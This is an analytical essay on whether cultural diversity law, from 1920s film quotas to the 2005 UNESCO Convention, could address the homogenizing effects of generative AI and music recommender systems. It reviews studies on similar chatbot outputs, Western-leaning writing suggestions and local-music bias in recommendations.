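# Can cultural diversity law provide a basis for regulating homogenizing AI systems?

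## What is cultural diversity law, and what does it try to protect?

Cultural diversity law is a loose name for the rules states use to keep a range of films, songs, books and broadcasts in circulation, usually giving priority to their own national works. No country has a single cultural diversity code. The rules are spread across broadcasting acts, film fund statutes and radio licence conditions. In 2005 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also adopted a treaty, the *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (the 2005 Convention).

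Most of these rules assume that a person, such as a cinema owner, programme director or record shop buyer, chooses what others see and hear. Software now does much of that choosing. On a streaming service, a recommender system selects and orders existing works for each user. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Critics accuse both of homogenization, a fall in the diversity of what people make, see or hear, measured across many works or people rather than within a single work. Cultural diversity law is an obvious place to look for a remedy because states wrote much of it in response to an earlier fear that culture would become more uniform.

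### From film quotas to a treaty

The earlier fear was of Hollywood films, which poured into European cinemas in the 1920s. *The International Film Industry* quotes one study's conclusion that by 1927 British film-making was "well on the way to extinction". Governments responded by limiting imports, though accounts differ on when this began. *The International Film Industry* puts Germany first, in 1925, while Terramedia's *quotas and levies* records a German limit from 1 January 1921, which let in foreign film equal to 15 per cent of the footage that Germany had produced in 1919. The 1925 date probably refers to the rule that replaced this limit and allowed one imported feature for every German one. France followed in 1927 with permits to import nine foreign films for every French film. According to *Harvard business reports* (1930), a second French decree, in May 1928, tied the permits to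 exports, so that a producer who proved the sale of a French film in another film-producing country could release seven foreign films in France.

Britain instead used a screen quota. Its Cinematograph Films Act, in force from January 1928, required cinemas to reserve part of their screening time, at first 5 per cent, for British films. Unlike an import quota, which limits films from abroad, a screen quota guarantees domestic films a place without restricting the rest of the programme. The Second World War ended much of this protection, and most European countries had to start again. Import limits nevertheless survived for a while. According to Terramedia, France held American films to a core of 110 import licences until a 1960 pact loosened the limit.

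Broadcasting quotas extended the British idea to radio and television. Private radio stations in France have had to play at least 40 per cent French-language songs since 1994, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), a survey of how states carry out the 2005 Convention, reports that 47 per cent of the parties had domestic, regional or language quotas for free-to-air television and 24 per cent had them for subscription video on demand. Among developing countries, the streaming figure was 5 per cent. Joux points out that music quotas binding radio but not streaming platforms could weaken the stations on which diversity policy depends.

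By the 1990s these measures had become the subject of a trade dispute. In the debates around the new World Trade Organization, France argued for a "cultural exception", and Canada, which borders the largest exporter of entertainment, made much the same case. Their argument was roughly that a film is a product but also carries a language, shared memories and a society's picture of itself. Viewers pay to be entertained and have little reason to pay for the rest, so a free market will supply too little of it. A country can also replace its own steel with imports of the same quality, but it cannot import films about itself. The United States replied that this was ordinary protectionism and that audiences chose Hollywood films because they liked them.

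The 2005 Convention gave the French and Canadian argument a legal form. Its preamble rejects treating cultural goods and services as "solely having commercial value", and its articles confirm that states may adopt cultural measures on their own territory. The Convention took effect in 2007. *Towards guiding principles* (Vlassis, 2020), a study for the Canadian government, counted 148 member states and the European Union as of March 2020.

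The Convention protects "cultural expressions", which it defines as expressions that result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies and have cultural content. The drafters chose this narrow term deliberately. *An Evaluation of the Diversity of the Film Market*, a study from the French culture ministry, notes that UNESCO's older definition of culture included all the spiritual, material, intellectual and emotional features of a society, and argues that nobody could have drafted a workable treaty about something so broad. The Convention lets a state make room for domestic works but also asks it to stay open to other cultures, and these two aims can conflict.

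### The five tools

Quotas reserve a minimum share of screen time, airtime, or a streaming service's catalogue for works that a law counts as domestic, usually based on who made them, where, or in which language. The French radio rule, for example, is a quota on airtime.

A prominence duty governs where a service displays certain works. The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand services to ensure that European works make up at least 30 per cent of their catalogues. It also requires them to make those works prominent, for example with a dedicated section that users can reach from the home page. Without the prominence duty, a service could meet the quota with cheap titles placed where users would never see them.

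Levies and investment duties move money from the firms that distribute culture to the people who make it. France levies roughly a tenth of the price of every cinema ticket, and its national film centre, the CNC, uses the proceeds to support film. Ticket sales for American blockbusters therefore help finance competing French films. An investment duty requires a broadcaster or streaming service to spend part of its revenue directly on domestic production, without going through a public fund.

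Colombia subsidizes audiovisual production with public money, through a 40 per cent cash rebate on audiovisual services and a 35 per cent transferable tax credit. UNESCO credits the scheme with more than US$499 million in investment, including in series that Netflix and Amazon made there, such as *Narcos*. The same account includes a warning that reliance on global platforms can push out independent producers and homogenize content. Subsidies that bring film crews to Bogotá create jobs there, but they may not add a Colombian point of view to what the world watches.

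Reporting and transparency duties make information public. The Convention requires states to report to UNESCO every four years. South Korea wrote the protection of diverse public opinion into its Broadcasting Act in 2009 and in 2018 opened Mediastat, a public portal with statistics on broadcasting use, audience behaviour and market competition. The portal has also covered streaming since 2023. Few countries have as much data on what their citizens do online. Only 48 per cent of parties told UNESCO that they had statistics or studies on access to digital media, and UNESCO suggests that this is partly because platforms are reluctant to share data.

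Levies and subsidies act before a film is made, catalogue quotas affect what a service offers, and prominence duties affect what viewers see as they choose what to watch. This matters a good deal for AI because the two kinds of system also enter the chain at different stages.

### How AI comes between a work and its audience

A recommender system chooses from a stock of existing works. It uses a record of what users have played, skipped, finished or searched for to estimate how likely each user is to play or finish each work. One common method looks at what people with similar histories liked. Another compares labels on the works, such as genre, language or tempo. The system then ranks the works by these estimates, displays the top few, and adds the user's reaction to the record for the next round.

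A film can therefore sit in a catalogue for years and reach almost nobody. It lacks discoverability, the policy term for the likelihood that people come across a work they did not know of and were not looking for. UNESCO calls availability necessary but insufficient for discoverability. Labelling also matters, because a song with missing or wrong labels is harder for the software to place, and a group of music-industry bodies in Quebec has written a labelling guide for this reason. Vlassis writes that the large platforms have "unparalleled gatekeeping powers". Still, these platforms work with a list, and a regulator can count what is on it and check the order.

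A generative model has no such list. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of text, images or recordings. Text models are trained to predict the next fragment of a word, and many image models to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. After each batch of errors, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to improve the next guess slightly. Patterns that are frequent in the collection affect those numbers more than rare ones do. Developers usually add further training that rewards the kinds of answer people rate highly. When a parent asks for a bedtime story, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the story is finished.

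Thousands of stories shaped that answer, but the model comes between them and their audience by giving the child a substitute. A model can also contribute while a work is being made, as when a songwriter asks it for a second verse, and the listener may never know. Generative AI and recommender systems overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot what to watch gets newly written text that serves as a recommendation, often with three titles where a streaming home page would show dozens.

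### What diversity means, and why domestic share is something else

Judging whether any of this makes culture more uniform, or whether a law has made it less so, requires a measure of diversity. The usual starting point is *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007), which divides diversity into variety (how many kinds of thing there are), balance (how evenly they are represented) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). Each is necessary, but none is enough alone. In Stirling's example, twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Stirling also insists that diversity is a property of a whole system and never of one of its elements, although people in policy debates often talk as if a single option could be diverse. A cinema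 programme, for example, may become diverse by including a Senegalese film, but the film itself is not diverse.

The effective number combines variety and balance in one figure. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains it as the number of types a perfectly even collection would need to be as diverse as the real one. A simple version is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share.

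Suppose a radio station plays 100 songs a day, spread evenly over 10 artists, 2 of whom are domestic. The domestic share is 20 per cent, the artists' squared shares add up to 0.10, and the effective number of artists is 10. A law then requires a domestic share of 40 per cent. The station complies by giving 40 plays to one domestic star and 10 each to six foreign artists. The squared shares now add up to 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, and the effective number drops to about 4.5. The station no longer plays two of the foreign artists, or one of the two domestic artists the law was supposed to help. It could also have complied by playing four domestic and six foreign artists 10 times each, which would have kept the effective number at 10.

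| | Before the rule | After, with one domestic star | After, with four domestic artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists played | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Domestic artists | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Domestic share of plays | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Effective number of artists | 10 | about 4.5 | 10 |

The result does not depend on the choice of formula. The sum of squared shares is also the standard index of market concentration. On the scale competition authorities use, the station's score rises from 1,000 to 2,200, past the 2,000 threshold for high concentration in the *Evaluation of the Diversity of the Film Market*. Van Dam's preferred version, which uses entropy and gives more weight to rare types, yields about 5.7 instead of 4.5, a smaller but still steep fall.

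Something close to this happened in France. When members of parliament were voting on changes to the radio quota, The Independent reported that ten songs made up 74 per cent of the French music on the station NRJ. A law of July 2016 then limited how far heavy rotation could count towards the quota. Under an amendment tabled in committee at the Assemblée nationale, if a station's ten most-played French-language songs take more than half of its French-language plays, the plays beyond that half no longer count. If a station had 1,000 plays, 400 of them French-language, and the same concentration as NRJ, its top ten songs would have 296 plays. That is 96 above the limit of 200, so only 304 plays would count, about 30 per cent of the total, when the quota requires 40 per cent. A legislature can therefore write balance into a quota, but only after it notices the problem.

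Disparity is harder to put into a statute. One index, which van Dam calls Rao–Stirling diversity, multiplies the shares of every pair of types by the distance between them and adds up the results. If the radio station's 10 original artists all made similar dance music, at a distance of 0.2 from one another on a scale from 0 to 1, the index is 0.18. If the 7 artists who remain after the quota are much less alike, at a distance of 0.6, it rises to 0.47. On this measure, the quota has made the station more diverse after all. That result depends on who sets the distances, and Stirling doubts that there is one right way to combine the three parts of diversity into a single index.

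Lawmakers have mostly used national origin as a proxy for diversity, assuming that domestic works differ from foreign ones. This is reasonable when Hollywood films fill the cinemas, but less so as domestic producers copy the foreign formula. The *Evaluation of the Diversity of the Film Market* calls nationality on its own a reductive measure. It sorted 5,650 films from six European countries into 19 categories by nationality and language, type of producer, artistic recognition and age. It also found that copies in circulation were spread less evenly across the categories than the films on release, and ticket sales less evenly still. Rules about which films are on offer may therefore do little to change what people watch.

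Diversity also has a drawback. Stirling observes that deliberate diversification means favouring options that would otherwise rank lower. This is almost literally true of a recommender system. To widen the selection, its operator has to show some works that the software scores lower, and some users will like the result less.

UNESCO found that only one of 148 AI bills passed around the world had culture as its main subject. Extending existing cultural diversity law to AI instead would depend on three conditions. First, the law's text must cover AI systems, which its drafters mostly did not have in mind. Second, its tools must have worked on cinemas, broadcasters and streaming services, because a rule that failed there is unlikely to succeed at the harder task of regulating AI. Third, other laws, especially those on trade and free expression, must permit the extension.

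## Do AI systems make culture more uniform?

Applying cultural diversity law to AI makes sense only if AI is affecting culture in something like the way Hollywood affected British cinemas in the 1920s. Researchers have looked for homogenization among the answers one model gives to the same request, between different models, between the people who use them, and between countries. Legislators wrote quotas to address the last of these. A model that gives repetitive answers may be a dull writing tool in every country without making Senegalese culture any more like American culture.

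Much of the early worry came from a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. They found that help from generative AI made individual writers more creative but their collected output less diverse. The models have changed a lot since then, and most later work has tried to find out where the loss of diversity comes from and how large it is.

### Similar answers from one model and from many

The best-known test is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a social media motto. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness. A separate program converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-identical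 texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and their answers had an average similarity of 0.81. Jiang and colleagues could not establish why, but the models may share training data or have been trained on text that other models wrote. In either case, a country that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would not necessarily get more variety.

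In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the original study used too low a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two people who answer the same question in the same language will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61 per cent of the ordinary pairs in the original study. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but a real homogenizing effect remains, since ordinary pairs exceed 0.8 two to three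 times as often as pairs with different ideas.

The same critique disputed the original paper's most quoted example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 25 models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two visible clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. Some answers offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1 per cent used a river, and the entropy-based effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

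Even with this correction, the answers vary little. If two people each receive one of those 617 answers at random, the chance that both get a river is about 72 per cent. But time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so requests on other topics should give more varied results.

Nobody has a human baseline. The river has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and people might use it just as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Other measurements also lack a human baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. The number would be 1 if every model had its own distinct style,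 and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. It is hard to say whether 8 is alarming without knowing how 25 human writers would score. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism and call the comparison with unrelated answers "not a matched baseline".

### Where the variety goes, and whether it can come back

Post-training, the later stage that draws on people's ratings, may be the cause. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared eight families of open models before and after this stage. The researchers asked 29 models for a solution to climate change, using 64 different wordings, and sorted keywords from the 92,800 answers into 48 topics. Answers were most varied before post-training, and among the post-trained models, the larger ones gave less varied answers than the smaller ones.

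The study also found that mentions of renewable energy became much more common, while mentions of alternative economic systems and social or political change became rarer. Peter and colleagues report that large post-trained models were almost 45 times more likely to mention renewable energy, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a topic appeared in 30 per cent of answers before, an odds ratio of 45 would put it in about 95 per cent afterwards, roughly three times as many. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, answers shifted in a similar way, towards universal basic income and away from reforms aimed at landlords. The average distance between keywords fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

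These are topics of public argument rather than songs or films, so the results are only limited evidence about culture in the 2005 Convention's sense. The baseline is again a model rather than a group of people. As Peter and colleagues acknowledge, post-training also removes toxic and false answers, so some of the loss of variety is desirable.

Whether developers can restore the rest is disputed. The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Pooled across models, the answers then varied along nearly three times as many dimensions of the embedding. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due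 to chance. The rewordings seem to have spread the answers out without clearly adding new ideas, and nobody assessed the quality of the metaphors.

Peter and colleagues also had mixed results. When they told newer models to brainstorm before answering, the answers became more varied, but alternative economic systems stayed rare. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, kept the widest range of topics, although it too favoured some and neglected others.

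*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) is more pessimistic about prompting. Rios-Sialer reads earlier research as showing that the narrowing is embedded in post-training data and that adjustments at the time of use cannot close the gap. Jiang and colleagues now recommend remedies both in training and at the time of use, arguing that users should not have to select special settings to get a varied answer. But the company that runs a chatbot can add its own instructions to every request without involving the user, which weakens that argument. Researchers also often measure the gains from retraining by word choice or embeddings, which may not capture differences that a reader would care about.

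Not all uniformity needs a remedy. Everyone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer, while a person who asks for a second riddle wants a different riddle. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types by the kind of variation that would be useful. Solutions to a mathematical problem may differ in method but not in result. Answers about why Isaac Newton is famous may stress different facts, but a model that varied them carelessly could misrepresent history.

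To test the scheme, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Across 105 pairs, the judgments of language models that used the criteria for each type of request correlated closely with the human majority's, at 0.90 to 0.94. Embeddings reached 0.78, which is respectable but rather imprecise for a method the literature relies on so heavily. Jain and colleagues then built the criteria into the prompt, so that a model first classifies a request and then varies only what should vary. On the time metaphor, this widened the spread of answers by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, depending on the model.

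Rios-Sialer goes further, arguing that diversity means nothing until someone specifies which differences count. He asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. A researcher who counted settings or plot twists could find these stories diverse and miss that pattern. Laws that count only national origin could miss such patterns too.

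### When people write and compose with AI

The clearest experiment on differences between countries, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), compared 60 writers in India with 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite festival and an admired public figure, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the 118 participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

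The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of a little under half a standard deviation. This rise doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. The AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.12 by which they moved Americans towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects are small.

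A simple classifier also had more trouble telling the two groups apart. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent across all four tasks, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent on the email to the boss, a task that gave writers no reason to mention food or festivals. Agarwal and colleagues also ran a grammar check, which suggested that corrected English could not explain the change.

In their essays, Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, earthen lamps and firecrackers. Those who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family warmth, which are common to many festivals. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three Indians who wrote with AI named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none who wrote without it. Among Indians writing without AI, 13 of 24 chose an Indian public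 figure, compared with 16 of 36 writing with it. These counts are small, so they are only weak evidence.

The study has other limitations. Its main significance test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. The participants were crowdworkers paid two dollars to write with a 2024 model they could not instruct. A novelist who spends a month challenging a chatbot's suggestions may well have a different experience. However, many word processors and email programs offer suggestions in the same form as the study did, and their users cannot easily change the model's cultural defaults either.

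The experiment also found homogenization within each country. With AI, Indian essays became more similar to one another by 0.26 standard deviations, and American essays by 0.33. Yet individual Indian essays used a wider vocabulary than before. An assistant can therefore enrich individual texts while making them more alike, much as Doshi and Hauser had found.

Music generators show a similar pull towards the mainstream. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared generated tracks in regional genres with real recordings. For five of six genres, tracks from the generator Mureka were closer to pop and rock than the real recordings were. Another generator, Suno, produced opera and ghazal (sung poetry from South Asia and the Middle East) that were closer to real pop than to real opera or ghazal. Listeners confirmed the pattern, but the researchers had chosen examples that showed it, so the listening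 test does not show how often it occurs.

AI might also do the opposite and help small languages, by making it cheap to write in or translate into languages with few professional writers. These experiments cannot show whether it does, because Jiang and colleagues kept only English requests and Agarwal and colleagues' participants wrote in English. The suggestions reduced the Indian participants' writing time by 35 per cent, but this made it easier to write in a very large language. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which models trained and questioned in Arabic still leaned towards Western content. A tool could therefore keep a small language in use and still change what people say in it.

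### Do recommender systems push out local music?

Recommender systems raise a more familiar problem, because the works already exist and most have a country of origin. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated what happens when such a system keeps learning from its own recommendations. The simulation began with the listening histories of about 12,000 users of the music site Last.fm. In each round, a recommender offered every user ten new tracks, the simulated user played one, and the system retrained on the enlarged record. The top track had about a 15 per cent chance of being played and the tenth about 6 per cent. After 100 rounds, the researchers compared the results with the users' original listening histories.

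| Type of recommender | Local music in recommendations | US music in recommendations | Local music in listening histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks (Pop) | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% |
| Neural network (NeuMF) | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% |
| Compressed listening profiles (MultiVAE) | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% |
| Pairwise ranking (BPR) | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% |
| Graph of users and tracks (LightGCN) | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% |
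| Similar tracks (ItemKNN) | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% |

The percentages are relative changes. Local music made up about 18 per cent of listening at the start, so the neural network's 39.7 per cent cut would leave it with about 11 per cent of recommendations. Because the methods differ so much, a company can change how much local music it recommends by choosing different standard software. The changes for LightGCN and for ItemKNN's local share are small enough to be chance.

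Averages can also hide changes in what individual users hear. ItemKNN kept the overall local share almost unchanged, yet it altered the mix of countries in individual users' histories more than any other method except the simple popularity list. Users' histories in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy were among those that moved furthest from their original mix. In many countries, the local share fell without a clear rise in the American share, which suggests that music from third countries replaced the local tracks.

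Simulated users do not search for songs, hear them at parties or cancel subscriptions, and Last.fm's users are not typical. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) used data from Deezer, a streaming service, to repeat an earlier study by the same group. The data covered 10,000 users each in France, Germany and Brazil. The earlier study had found that NeuMF recommended less local music than people chose to play. With the same country labels and lists of ten tracks, both NeuMF and ItemKNN recommended more local music than Deezer's users chose to play.

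The two groups of listeners had different tastes in music. Only one of the ten tracks that French Last.fm users played most was by a French act, and British bands dominated the list. On Deezer, seven of the top ten were by French acts, most of them rappers. A system trained on the Last.fm data would therefore underestimate the demand for French rap.

Matrosova and colleagues then showed that such results are fragile. The bias could change direction when they trained a system on one country instead of all of them, or when they asked for longer lists. It also depended on what counted as local. French artists had 50 per cent of labelled streams in France when artists were labelled by where they were active, but 34 per cent when they were labelled by where they came from. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music with the first kind of label and towards it with the second. For Brazil,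 no source of labels covered more than 41 per cent of streams. If a regulator tried to prove that a service disadvantages domestic music, the outcome could depend on which definition of local it chose.

Chatbots are starting to do some of the same work. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, to list the top 100 musicians and to rate different countries' musical cultures numerically. Both tests showed a strong preference for Western music. The models are now old, but the mechanism is close to the one that worried film-makers a century ago, because each Western musician on a list of fixed length leaves one fewer place for musicians from elsewhere.

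### The charts tell a different story

In several large datasets, countries' music charts diverged as streaming grew, the opposite of what we would expect if recommender systems were making countries more alike. *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) followed Spotify's daily top 200 in 39 countries from January 2017 to June 2020. It measured variety, balance and disparity (based on songs' acoustic features), both separately and combined in the Rao–Stirling index. More songs, artists and record labels reached the charts over time, and national charts grew more distinct from one another. Data from iTunes, which sells downloads, showed a similar rise in diversity.

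Page and Dalla Riva (2023), in *‘Glocalisation’ of Music Streaming within and across Europe*, measured the share of domestic artists among the ten biggest songs of 2012, 2017 and 2022 in ten European countries. In eight of the countries, the domestic share was highest, or tied for highest, in 2022. Poland went from one domestic song in ten to seven, and Italy from three to seven. Swedish hits were more often in Swedish in 2022 than in 2012, when they often had English lyrics.

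Ten songs a year is a small sample, and one star's release date can shift the result. This probably happened in the Netherlands, where the domestic share rose from 10 to 60 per cent and then fell back to 30. Page is a former chief economist of Spotify, which has an interest in the finding. Ireland did not share in the trend. No Irish artist had a top-ten song at home in any of the three years, and only three songs in the Irish top 100 of 2022 were by Irish acts. Page and Dalla Riva's follow-up, *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music ‘glocalisation’ trends*, identifies the larger markets as the main beneficiaries, which weakens the case that streaming alone will protect small cultures.

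Other data are more mixed. *The Sound of Diversity* (2025), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, followed charts in 17 countries from 2013 to 2022 and found that national trends diverged. Its figures come from iTunes downloads, so they are not a direct test of streaming. *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* used weekly charts from ten countries between 1990 and 2015. It found that the acoustic diversity of hits fell when iTunes and then YouTube were the new way to get music, and rose significantly once services like Spotify arrived. This suggests that new technologies do not always make music more uniform.

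None of the chart studies isolates the effect of recommender systems. Bello and Garcia report that algorithmic recommendations accounted for at most a fifth of Spotify's streams, and that listeners who relied more on them heard less diverse music. Spotify also changed its recommender in March 2019, and people who joined later tended to like local music more than early users did. Streaming brought larger catalogues and cheaper distribution along with recommenders, so national charts could have diverged because of the recommenders or in spite of them. Page and Dalla Riva credit TikTok, which is built around a recommender system, with launching many of the Italian and French hits.

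The simulations and writing experiments, by contrast, isolate the software's effects, but in artificial conditions, and nobody has yet traced those effects in a country's published books or songs. The two bodies of evidence therefore contradict each other less directly than they first appear to, because a recommender can shift listening towards foreign music while other changes have a stronger effect in favour of domestic music.

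Some of the domestic gains were also narrow, since all six French songs in the French top ten of 2022 were rap. In Spain, artists from Spanish-speaking countries had nine of the top ten songs, but most of those artists were Latin American. The nine songs would count toward a quota for Spanish-language music, but most would not count toward a quota for music by Spanish nationals.

### Which of these harms resembles the old one?

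Quotas rest on the assumption that a foreign work takes a place a local work could have had. This applies well to recommendation, since a home page has limited room. A neural network that cuts the local share from 18 to 11 per cent has much the same effect as a programme director who favours American pop. The legal analogy is therefore strong, but the evidence of actual damage is weak. The Deezer results show the opposite bias, and the largest European markets have more domestic hits than before. A small country that shares a language with a large neighbour has more reason for concern, although Page and Dalla Riva attribute Ireland's position partly to the pull of London's record companies, which began long before streaming.

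The writing in the Indian essays moved towards American norms, as defenders of national cinema have always feared, but no American work displaced an Indian one. An Indian author in India wrote about Diwali, and the usual legal tests would count the essay as domestic. They would also count an Urdu ghazal that a musician in Lahore made with Suno as domestic, however much it sounded like pop. Nationality rules missed domestic copies of foreign formulas long before AI, but a writing assistant can put the same formula into millions of texts while people are still typing them.

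Repetition by chatbots does not favor foreign culture over domestic culture. When chatbots keep describing time as a river, users in Ohio see fewer alternatives, such as a thief or a candle, just as users in Odisha do. American essays lost variety along with Indian ones. Reserving a share of answers for domestic models would do little if those models gave the same answers as foreign ones. The narrowing of climate solutions is a different problem, closer to the concern for diverse public opinion in South Korea's Broadcasting Act than to the aims of film quotas.

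The nearest modern equivalent of the 1920s would be large numbers of cheap AI-generated songs and stories taking audiences and income away from local artists. Sales, plays and earnings would show whether that is happening. The studies of generative AI described here measured the similarity of texts and sounds, so they don't show how many local works have been displaced.

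## Does the 2005 UNESCO Convention already apply to AI?

The 2005 Convention does not mention AI. Its preamble describes the rapid development of information and communication technologies as both a new opportunity for contact between cultures and a challenge to their diversity, but its drafters were probably thinking of satellite television and downloads. Under Article 3, the Convention applies to policies and measures that its parties adopt to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions. It therefore governs what states do about AI, rather than AI systems or the companies that run them.

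A government that wants to rely on the Convention has to show that its AI rule is a cultural measure. Under Article 4, the rule must either focus on culture or be designed to have a direct effect on cultural expressions, for example on how people create, distribute or access them. An order requiring a streaming service to recommend more local films would pass this test. A general AI safety law that happened to help local musicians would not, because it wasn't designed to have that effect.

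### A treaty for any technology

On a broad reading, the Convention is technologically neutral. Article 4 defines cultural diversity to include diverse modes of artistic creation, production, distribution and enjoyment, "whatever the means and technologies used". On this reading, a state's power to regulate what cinemas show extends to the home pages of streaming services, which have taken over much of the cinema's role.

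Recommender systems fit this reading well, because most of the films and songs they arrange are works that people made. A streaming service is also a cultural service under Article 4, which defines the term as covering services that "embody or convey" cultural expressions. Chatbots fit less well, because the same definition depends on the specific attribute, use or purpose being considered. A chatbot might be a cultural service when a user asks it for a novel to read, but not when the user asks it to repair a spreadsheet. A cultural rule could probably apply only to the first use.

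Generative AI can also come under the treaty as a threat to other works. Britain's screen quota of 1928 protected British films by regulating cinemas, and Parliament did not have to decide whether Hollywood films deserved protection too. Similarly, a state could protect musicians' songs by limiting the number of AI-generated songs on a music service, whatever the legal status of the generated songs.

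However, the phrase about technologies is part of a definition and gives no one any legal power. It also refers to modes of artistic creation, which leaves open whether a model that produces a song without human direction is engaged in artistic creation.

### Is AI output a cultural expression?

Under Article 4, a cultural expression must have cultural content and result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies. AI output can meet the first condition fairly easily, because cultural content includes meanings and values that "originate from or express cultural identities". A generated ghazal may meet this condition by expressing a cultural identity, even if it does not originate from one, and listeners may well hear it that way.

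The creativity condition is harder to meet. A songwriter who asks a model for a second verse, rejects four versions and rewrites the fifth has clearly created something, using the model as a tool, much like a synthesizer. At the other extreme, a company might set up a program that generates and uploads thousands of songs that nobody there ever hears. A parent who types one line to get a bedtime story is somewhere in between. The Convention does not specify how much a person has to contribute.

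It seems more natural to read the Convention as excluding output without a real human contribution from "cultural expressions", although no court has the power to settle the question for all parties. Someone could argue that even the unheard songs qualify, because the model learned from millions of recordings and its output therefore results, at some distance, from the creativity of whole societies. But this argument is too broad, since it would make almost any text with some cultural content a cultural expression as long as a computer had derived it from human writing. It also fits poorly with the rest of the treaty, which is largely about people who make culture. Article 6 includes support for artists among the measures a state may take, and Article 7 requires states to try to recognize artists' contribution. UNESCO's 2026 survey of cultural policy likewise recommends measures to safeguard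 "human creativity" as AI spreads, although the survey is not an official statement of UNESCO's position.

On the narrower reading, a chatbot's answers are not cultural expressions, so a lack of variety among them does not reduce the diversity of cultural expressions. When four out of five generated metaphors for time involve a river, nothing that the treaty protects has become less diverse. A government that wanted more varied metaphors would have to show that the chatbot affects what people write or which works they can find. It would also struggle to justify promoting a national chatbot's stories as domestic cultural goods.

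Yet the same reading helps a government that wants to protect artists. Suppose a radio station has to fill 40 per cent of its airtime with songs in the national language. If generated songs count as cultural expressions, the station has a good argument that they should also count towards the quota, and it could meet the quota cheaply without playing a single local musician. If they do not count, the state can exclude them from quotas and subsidies and stay well within the treaty's purpose. A foreign company then could not easily defend its generated songs by citing the treaty's call for openness to other cultures.

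A ministry should therefore prefer the narrower reading if it wants to protect musicians and the broader one if it wants to diversify chatbots' answers. If it wants to do both, it will have trouble arguing for both readings at once.

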